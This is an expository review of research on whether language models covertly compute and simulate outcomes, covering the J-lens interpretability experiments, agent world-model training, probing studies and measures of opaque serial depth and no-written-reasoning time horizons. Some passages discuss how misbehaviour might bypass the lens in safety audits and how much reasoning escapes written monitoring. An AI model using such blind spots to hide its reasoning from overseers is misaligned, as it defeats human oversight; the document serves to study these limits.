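Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly the whole 80-word list within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens displays as many related words.

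The J-space makes up a small part of the activations, but other parts of the network respond to it strongly. In the middle layers, an MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as do so for ordinary ones.

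### Replacing the step in the middle

When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, Sonnet's answer changed from "8" to "6". They tried similar swaps on 50 factual questions that each had one unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All 50 intermediate concepts had single-token names, which suit the lens, so swaps may succeed less often for other concepts.

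Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the median case than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal as an intermediate step. If the animal swap had worked only because the "ant" vector contained a little of "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects reviews of the work that Anthropic invited from outside experts and published. One reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, considers a related explanation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them to get "Paris", without first identifying France. Nanda thinks this is unlikely, because in the relevant layers swapping the intermediate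 concept worked much better than swapping the answer. But in some of the prompts he examined in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the order of the steps may be less clear there.

The researchers also tested whether the swap would have worked with any representation of "spider" or only with one in the J-space. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each probe into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder, then repeated the swap with each part.

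| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The ordinary J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of the 28% arises because later layers can reconstruct the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this, the remainder had little effect, as the last row shows. Most of the model's representation of "spider" therefore seems to contribute little to the next step, at least on questions of this kind.

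The same small part of the representation that supports unspoken reasoning steps, the J-space part, also supports the model's reports of what it was asked to think of. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet answered "Soccer", but it answered "Rugby" after the representation of soccer was swapped for that of rugby. Across many categories, swapping only the J-space part of a concept's representation put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the rest did so in 5%.

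An intermediate concept can be in a different language from the conversation. When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", and the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

Several later computations can also use the same concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

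### Three sums in order

The question about spiders has only one hidden step. To find a longer chain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model completed with 49. At the last token of the prompt, the top entry in the readout was 21 around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the final layers.

The researchers checked these depths without the lens. They compared average activations from prompts where an intermediate value was 21 with those from prompts where it was some other number, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing the 42 only around layer 79, the same depths where the lens had shown those values.

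Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 then tested what the model did with each value:

| Original step | Replacement | Answer after the swap | Calculation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 | 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

In all three cases, the new answer rose from negligible probability to become the model's most probable answer. The first two rows are the most informative because the replacement was 63 both times, yet the answers differed. The model carried out whatever operations remained at that point in the calculation. If the swap had simply pushed a number towards the output, the two answers should have been the same.

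The lens showed the word "doubled", which does not appear in the prompt. The model seems to have combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation before applying it.

The lens could not show the whole calculation, however. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently adds them outside the J-space and only the total appears there. Swapping the 7 partly worked. The researchers also diagrammed how the identified steps influenced one another and found that most of the influence on the answer came from activity the lens could not identify.

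### A planned rhyme and a choice

The lens can also find a word the model has planned but not yet written. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Sonnet wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed "coming" to "morning" as well as changing the rhyme, so this is backward planning, as when the comparison disappeared after Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit". This example is a single couplet, and the affected word is right next to the rhyme, so it doesn't settle how far back the planned word shapes a line.

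In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a record of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although the prompt had mentioned both options. When the researchers swapped these strategies between the two versions, the model's choice flipped in both directions.

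Nanda finds this case particularly convincing because predicting the next token gives the model no obvious reason to represent a strategy at that full stop. The model appears to have chosen a strategy and stored it there for later use. However, it needed only a rule like "repeat what went well", which it could follow without predicting the outcome of choosing either letter.

### Calculating while copying

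The closest parallel to motor imagery on instruction is prompting a model to do one thing in its activations while writing another. In one test, Sonnet had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly", and the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

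When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words for the activity, such as "imagine" and "thinking". Over many trials, the intended concept or result almost never appeared if the prompt didn't mention the task. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and generally more often in larger models.

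Much of this effect may have come from simply naming the concept or sum in the prompt. When a prompt named the target but gave no instruction about it, the target appeared nearly as often as when the model was told to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about something hardly reduced its presence. Only prompts that described the concept as irrelevant to the task clearly did so. The model therefore has some control over what enters its J-space, but less than the fruit and arithmetic examples suggest.

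The researchers also compared imagined properties with real ones. They showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the readout. They also used a probe that responds to real Python code, with any J-space component removed, and its reading barely changed. They found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. Imagining the code as Python seems to have added a label to the model's representation of the code without changing the rest. This is a much more limited kind of imagining than running an emulator, which would have to produce at least some features of the imagined thing.

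The model had some difficulty doing a sum while concentrating on a concept. The answer appeared prominently in the lens on 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, but on 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept. The lens rarely showed both the answer and the concept at the same token. Two concepts without a sum did not interfere with each other in this way. Glover and Baran found something comparable in people, whose imagined reaches got worse when they had to count backwards.

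In these copying experiments, the researchers read the activations but did not intervene on them. The model had to copy the same sentence whatever the sum came to, so nothing in the task depended on the "seven". The experiments show that a model can calculate covertly while it writes about something else, but they cannot show that the model uses the result.

### What the model can do without the J-space

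A model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens, or use information that does appear there without relying on that representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, but the model relied on it there for only some of them.

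The separation was even clearer for line lengths. To break a line of text in the right place, a model has to track how many characters the line contains. Sonnet did this without any numbers appearing in the lens, and swapping numbers in the J-space did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. In one case, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

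To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers ablated it by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token from the activations across a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt unspoken steps and not the output.

The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It also made Haiku 4.5 much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. It had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging grammar and sentiment, or finding answers in a given passage. The ablated model remained fluent in ordinary text, but its continuations tended to miss what the context implied, such as the topic of a medical paper.

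Smaller ablations could be selective. After reading about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, the model could name the country or, if asked, a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space band left the model able to name France but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The model apparently needs an early representation of the word to avoid saying it.

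The ablation hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to written steps taking over the job of the J-space. A model that has written "21" can attend back to that token and no longer has to carry the number through its layers to the next operation. The ablation may also have done less damage because it spared words the model was about to write, which would have included many of the intermediate results when the model wrote out its working. The comparison does not separate these two explanations, but both involve the model writing down its intermediate results.

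### What the lens misses

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. When an answer depended on "photosynthesis", it could show only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's activations at points where the word was the natural continuation, and compared this with the average for other words. The template lens identified "photosynthesis", and using it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. It handled long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

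A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whether the model had combined them into a fact or merely had all three active. This is a serious gap for predicted events, because "box", "left" and "wall" could describe several different situations.

The researchers can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. They also don't know whether the lower third of the network lacks such concepts or holds them in a form the lens can't read. They used the lens in safety audits, but warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. An empty readout is therefore only weak evidence that a step did not occur.

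### What outside experts made of it

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's many specialised systems work mostly in parallel and outside awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, reviewed the paper. They see close parallels between this workspace and the J-space, which has limited capacity and plays a role in flexible reasoning, and they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research.

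Dehaene and Naccache first objected that the researchers had not shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The researchers then blended the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations reflected the blend, but from about layer 38 they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested that the J-space should matter for linking events separated by a gap. In preliminary tests, ablating it impaired the model's ability to complete a sequence from its first word when other words separated that word from the completion, but not when the two were adjacent.

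They still see major differences between language models and the brain, including the models' lack of a body and of lasting memory for events. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that keep circulating, whereas signals in a forward pass only move from earlier layers to later ones. They suggest that successive layers may partly make up for this, as in the arithmetic example, and that written tokens do so over longer stretches.

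Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, mostly from the research group Eleos AI, are more cautious. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but are not yet convinced that these belong to one unified system. The lens selects vectors for their effects on later output, so their influence on many parts of the network is unsurprising and might work through separate mechanisms. This also matters for covert simulation, because a model could chain sums through one mechanism and have nothing comparable for chaining events.

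Nanda sets the comparison with consciousness aside. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens shows it approximately. His team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which is useful independent support because all the original reasoning experiments used Anthropic's own models. The team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences, and saw early signs that these tokens helped the model interpret the sentences. Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and to produce false positives. He also notes that it shows which values a model is working with, but shows how the model computes them only indirectly, through interventions like the swaps.

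### Is a calculation a rollout?

The arithmetic experiment has the form of a rollout if the running total counts as a state and each operation as an action. The model represents 42 without having written it, obtains it by doubling 21, and uses it to reach the answer. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" or 21 with 63 changes the answer as it should. These changes resemble the interventions proposed for the five-square agent. Of the experiments on language models so far, this one gives the best evidence that a model passes the third test, which requires each step to build on the one before.

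However, the prompt specifies every operation. The model doesn't have to compare the results of doubling and tripling and choose one, so doubling is not a candidate action. The total is also a quantity, not a situation that the model's behaviour would bring about. The chain is an unspoken inference with several steps, like the agent's reasoning from the lamp's position to the food's position. The step from webs to spiders to legs is also an inference, but a shorter one.

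The planned rhyme represents a future state. The researchers changed the couplet's planned ending and found that the earlier words changed to fit it, but they did not test whether changing the earlier words would change the planned ending. The choice between A and B involves two possible actions, but the words the researchers found named a strategy, "repeat" or "switch", and none described what would happen after either choice.

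## Do language models simulate the outcomes of actions?

An agent is a language model that acts on its surroundings, for example by typing commands into a computer, and reads the response before it acts again. It can usually choose among several actions that lead to different states. Unlike a planned rhyme or a sum, a rollout in an agent would therefore include a candidate action, a predicted consequence, and a choice that depends on the prediction.

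### Training a model to predict what its actions will do

The clearest example of this pattern comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained language models to stand in for an agent's environment by predicting how it would respond:

$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

Here $c$ describes the environment, $o_{\le t}$ is everything it has shown so far, $a_{\le t}$ is every action up to and including the current one, and $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the predicted response. The training data came from more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. The phone and computer screens were also represented as text, listing the elements on them.

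Some predictions take many steps. In one case, the model had to predict the output of a command that fetched data from a local web server and passed it to a formatting program. The software that the server ran on was missing. The model worked out in writing that the server had never started, so the fetch would fail without a message, and the formatting program would receive nothing and stop with a particular error. It also predicted the size of a file by listing the characters one by one and counting 53 bytes.

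The team then tested whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent. They used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model on single predictions, with no tools and no tasks to complete. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also improved on the six other benchmarks, three of which covered kinds of tasks that were not in the prediction training.

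To explain the gains, the team looked for turns in which the agent had written down what it expected to happen next. These predictions matched the actual response 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% of the time afterwards.

One task was to set up a mailing list on a server running Postfix, an email program. Postfix kept rejecting messages to the list because it didn't recognise the address. Both versions of the agent considered adding a rule to route the messages to the mailing-list software. The untrained version predicted that this would be enough, on the assumption that Postfix checked addresses after routing, and tried one routing change after another until time ran out. The trained version wrote that Postfix would reject the address before consulting the routing rule. It added the address to the list of known recipients instead, and the server passed all the tests.

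The trained agent's reasoning has all the parts of a rollout. The agent considers an action, follows the consequences through several stages inside Postfix, and chooses a different action because of the result. But the simulation is in the written reasoning, so it isn't covert. The Qwen team calls it "mental simulation", meaning that the agent does it before running any command. The accuracy figures likewise cover only turns with a written prediction, so they don't measure any silent predictions the agent may have made in other turns.

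It is also unclear how much the predictions contributed to the gains. The team regards the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction made the agent more successful, but they didn't test whether changing a prediction changed the action. They also point out that predicting an environment exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the use of long contexts, any of which could help an agent. In the Postfix case, for example, the trained model may have known more about Postfix.

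### Compressing the future into a summary

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a model with 2 billion weights to write a short forecast before each action. The model describes how its plan is likely to unfold, lists a few milestones, and gives a percentage for its chance of success. This takes less text than writing out every expected response in full.

The model learned this in three stages. The researchers first took a large collection of agent records and inserted forecasts at random points. A language model that could see how each record continued had written these forecasts, so they described what really happened next. The researchers then taught the model to produce forecasts in a fixed format. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward milestones that came true and accurate estimates of success. The reward for the estimate was

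$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

where $q$ is the estimated chance of success and $I$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that gave itself an 80% chance would receive 0.96 for a success and −0.64 for a failure. At 20%, it would receive 0.36 and −0.04, so false confidence costs more than justified doubt.

Teaching the model the forecast format helped only after the first stage. Without that stage, it lowered the model's average score on seven sets of search questions from 38.2 to 37.4. The model's forecasts looked plausible but were often wrong, so it had evidently learned the format without learning to predict. With the first stage, the same format raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8, and the full method reached 50.6.

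Zhang and colleagues use "internalizing" to mean that the agent makes its own predictions instead of consulting a separate simulator. The forecast is ordinary text, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model might work through the intermediate states in its activations and write down only the gist. Or it might have learned which forecasts tend to fit which situations, much as someone can predict rain from a dark sky without simulating the weather. The training rewards both equally, and the researchers didn't examine the activations. The agent forecasts only the plan it is following, so it doesn't compare the likely outcomes of several plans.

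Other training methods also put the prediction in the text. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes agents that take in images and text, and that write a candidate action and an imagined next state before acting. *WMLLM* (2026) requires an agent to predict the consequences of a candidate solution and uses the prediction error as a training signal.

### Imagining letters

Some researchers instead give models problems that seem to require simulation. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) uses a task that psychologists developed to study mental images. In one example, the solver imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella.

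The researchers wrote 48 new problems of this kind and added 12 from the original 1989 study. They gave all 60 to language models and to 100 people, who heard the instructions and were not allowed to draw. Other people and the researchers then rated how well each answer fitted the intended shape, from 1 to 5.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
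| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The top three models clearly did better than people. The result for o3 did not reach the study's significance threshold, which was adjusted for the number of comparisons.

A model could solve the umbrella problem through language alone. A D on its back is a dome with a flat base, a J is a hooked handle, and a dome with a hooked handle is an umbrella. If models work this way, they should do better when they can write more. GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. Models also should not need pictures. When o3 had to generate an image at each step, its score fell to 2.77, though the images may have been poor, since image generators are bad at combining parts correctly.

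Most of the problems were new, so the models probably didn't remember the answers. They could still have solved them using language, which McCarty and Morales consider the most likely explanation. They conclude that even people may not need mental pictures for the task. The one participant who reported having no visual imagery came fifth out of 100.

The comparison with people was also uneven, because only the models could write notes. The instructions specified every transformation, so even a model that did the whole task without writing anything down would not have been choosing between actions based on their outcomes.

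### Pulleys

Physical problems should be harder to solve by description. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tested language models on pulley systems. Psychologists have long used these systems to study mental simulation, because people seem to animate the ropes and wheels in their minds. The models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. They received each diagram as code giving the position of every part and could reason step by step in writing.

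In the first study, four models from 2023 and 2024 gave the right number 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates depended most on the number of pulleys. Counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but it doesn't involve working out what happens when someone pulls the rope.

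The second study paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts, so counting no longer helped. The models chose the working system 80.7% of the time, but their explanations were often wrong. In one case, GPT-4 chose correctly but said the working system had more pulleys, when both had three. *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers that lacks the third study, takes this mismatch as a sign of a hidden model of the pulleys that the explanations didn't draw on. But the language models might only have noticed that the positions in the code looked disorderly.

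The third study ruled out that shortcut. The non-working systems were now neatly connected, but in a way that transferred no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 50.8%, no better than guessing. Of the three studies, only this one required the models to trace the effect of pulling the rope, and the two tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, could not do so even in writing. Both are now far behind the leading models, so the lasting value of the work is its method, which removes one shortcut at a time until only something like simulation would succeed.

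### Looking for a predicted state before the action

To find a silent prediction, researchers have to read an agent's activations before it acts and, ideally, change them.

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, came close to testing this with Gemma 2 9B. They trained the model on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm stacks blocks, until it solved nearly every new problem of the same size. They then stopped it partway through a plan, added each possible next action to the text in turn, and trained probes on the activations at that action. In the middle and upper layers, the probes distinguished legal actions from illegal ones almost perfectly. They also trained probes to predict the state that the action would lead to. These could predict whether the arm would be empty, but were poor at predicting which block would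 be on top of which.

This is a weaker sign of prediction than it may appear, because a probe could get the answer from the name of the action. The arm is always empty after a legal "put down" or "stack" and never empty after a legal "pick up" or "unstack". The probes struggled with the arrangement of the blocks, which depends on both the action and the state before it. Emami and colleagues also added the actions to the text themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model considers an action before writing it. They did not test whether the model uses the information the probes found. Models trained only on the shortest plans showed some sign of not using it. Probes separated legal from illegal Blocksworld actions, but the models ranked all the legal actions above the illegal ones in only 9% of plans.

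Other studies have probed models for their next action or for value, rather than for the outcome they expect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe predicted the next action of the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But the activations came from after the model had written its reasoning, and predicting an agent's move doesn't show where the agent expects it to lead. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) probed for value, an estimate of how well things are likely to go, in a grid world and a simulated online shop. It used activations from before the agent had written any reasoning or action. As the title suggests, agents can represent value without using it to choose actions. Even if they did use it, value is a score and doesn't describe a future state.

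Robot models are closer to Grush's emulator, because they learn from camera images and movements. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, 2025) studied a model that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. Their probes predicted how the scene would change from one step to the next more accurately from the model's activations than from the initial scene alone. They interpret this as evidence of an internal world model, but decoding alone doesn't show that the robot uses it.

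Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, include the candidate action explicitly. They ask whether a probe can predict some future quantity, such as the height of an object, from the robot's representation of the present scene and a proposed series of movements:

$$\psi(F_{\mathbf u}(x)) = \langle \lambda(x),\, \gamma_\psi(\mathbf u) \rangle$$

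Here $x$ is the current physical state, $F_{\mathbf u}(x)$ is the state after the movements $\mathbf u$, and $\psi$ picks out the quantity of interest. On the right, $\lambda(x)$ is the robot's representation and $\gamma_\psi(\mathbf u)$ is a list of weights calculated from the movements. The angle brackets mean that the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose the representation contains only the object's height, 20 cm, and the constant 1, so that $\lambda(x) = (20, 1)$. For a movement that lifts the object 5 cm, the probe could use the weights $(1, 5)$ and predict a height of 25 cm. For a lift of 10 cm, it could use $(1, 10)$ and predict 30 cm. Both predictions are correct and depend on the action, but the network represents only the present height, and the lift distance comes from the probe's weights.

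Jeong and colleagues prove that suitable representations can exist and report that, on a trained robot model, simple probes of this kind do nearly as well as more flexible ones. They also steer the robot towards a higher or lower value by adding a vector to the model's activations. This changes the robot's movement and therefore the outcome, but the vector may change the movement without first changing any prediction of where it will lead.

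None of these studies meets all four tests for a rollout, although others may. The missing experiment is to find the outcome that an agent internally predicts for one action, replace it with a worse one, and check whether the agent chooses differently. The Sokoban network, with its partial transition model, is still a better-supported case of covert simulation than any of these agents.

### Can a model simulate physical events without a body?

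Some researchers doubt that a system trained on text could ever simulate the physical world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that a language model can only continue a description of a fire, whereas a world model can simulate the heat, the loss of oxygen and the collapse of the building. According to the paper, a world model can represent the effects of an intervention because it takes the action as a separate input, while a language model learns only which events tend to appear together in text. The paper concedes that a world model trained only on observations can also learn false causes.

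Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between the symbolic simulation they attribute to language models and the sensorimotor simulation found in people. People keep checking their thinking against perception, while language models often have nothing external to check theirs against. Han and colleagues cite evidence that when models try to correct their own reasoning without feedback, they can make it worse.

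*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) offers experimental evidence for a difference between people and language models. The study analysed how vividly 2,743 people said they could imagine various scenes and sensations. Each person's ratings for the same sense tended to be similar, so someone who reported vividly imagining one smell usually reported the same for others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the clusters in people's ratings matched the senses at 0.87 to 1. For six open language models, the typical score was 0, because most of their ratings formed a single cluster.

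Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that people's ratings reflect memories built up through bodily experience, which text can't supply. But the study measured reports of vividness, and a model could predict how a ball will fall without giving humanlike ratings of how clearly it pictures the ball. The models also had to answer with only a number while playing assigned characters, some of whom supposedly had no mental imagery. No model with a body took part, so the study could not test whether a body would have made the difference.

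Those who think text may be enough cite what models have learned from it. McCarty and Morales cite findings that text-only models acquire spatial concepts and can form an internal layout of a place from descriptions of moving through it. The Qwen team cites a mathematical proof that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its environment. The proof implies that such an agent has a transition model, but not that it runs the model forward before it acts.

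*Qwen-AgentWorld* also weakens the argument about fire. Its models receive each action as an explicit input, and their training compares their predictions with the environment's actual responses. A language model can therefore learn from the consequences of actions if its training includes them. But these environments are computers, whose responses are mostly text. Words can describe a mail server completely but not a burning building, so predicting the server's behavior well is little evidence that a model could predict the fire's.

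Much of the disagreement is about what counts as simulation. If simulation has to reproduce sensations, as motor imagery does, a model trained only on text has no obvious way to learn it. The four tests require only that a system derive future states from possible actions, in whatever form it represents them. A body could still matter for accuracy, because a person who misjudges a reach soon feels the error, while a model trained only on descriptions of reaching gets no such feedback.

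## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

An agent that silently simulates an action has to finish the whole simulation before it writes its next token. How much it can simulate depends partly on its number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in a row without writing any down.

A forward pass can do many operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. A large team can add up a million receipts quickly by dividing them up, but it can't finish a treasure hunt any faster than one person if each clue gives the location of the next. A rollout is like the treasure hunt because each predicted state is computed from the one before.

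### The longest silent computation

Counting layers is a rough way to measure the limit, because designers divide networks into layers differently and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more exact measure. They break a network down into simple operations that each take at most two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between points that a person could read. In an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens. In symbols,

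$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\; \min_{C}\; (\text{length of the longest path through } C)$$

where $u$ is any readable point and $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $u$ from the readable points before it. Taking the minimum over circuits means that a network doesn't count as deep just because it does its work in a roundabout way.

Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second multiplies its four incoming values by weights in parallel (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps), and applies ReLU (one step). The output takes one step to multiply and two to add. The longest chain therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Wider layers would add few steps, because adding $n$ numbers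 in pairs takes only about $\log_2 n$ steps.

Finding the shortest circuit for a real model is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a known circuit, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger figure comes from $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps.

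A single layer does far less than a step of reasoning. When Opus 4.5 worked out a sum without writing out the steps, doubling 21 took about 8% of its layers. At that rate, a forward pass has room for about a dozen such operations in a row.

The restriction to circuits of reasonable size is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table with an entry for every possible input could give any answer in a few steps, as the five-square agent's table did, but a language model's table would be impossibly large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that there may be other shortcuts they haven't thought of.

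Doing much planning in one forward pass should be especially hard for a network of limited depth. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve all Markov decision processes, a general class of problems with states, actions and uncertain outcomes. Short rollouts could still fit in one pass. The Sokoban network extends its routes with only nine layers of computation per move, although it also carries its plan over from one move to the next.

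Other designs allow much longer silent chains. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L \,\big(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\big)$$

With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this comes to a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, according to Redwood Research. If the 60-layer model fed its hidden state back into itself in place of a token, each pass would add another 4,920, and four passes would exceed 17,000. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, also gain depth with every loop. A model that could read and write a memory of raw activations across many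 conversations would have no fixed limit on its depth.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. Redwood Research counts any text as readable if it comes from a model that first learned to imitate human writing, even if later training has made the text hard to follow. Text diffusion models are harder to classify because they draft many tokens at once and revise them over several passes. Their depth is low only if a person can understand the drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one such model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future models that reason in hidden states may not.

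### Time horizons without written reasoning

A model may do far less in practice than its depth allows. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and several topics in AI safety. Prompts and output restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

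The researchers rated each question by how long it takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks they had recorded times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the times after showing it examples of real ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \log t + b)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted parameters. The model's time horizon is the $t$ at which it has a 50% chance of being right. A horizon of three minutes therefore measures the difficulty of the questions, not how long the model takes.

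GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes of human time. A second measure of difficulty is the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model that reasons in writing, needed to answer a question correctly across eight attempts. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

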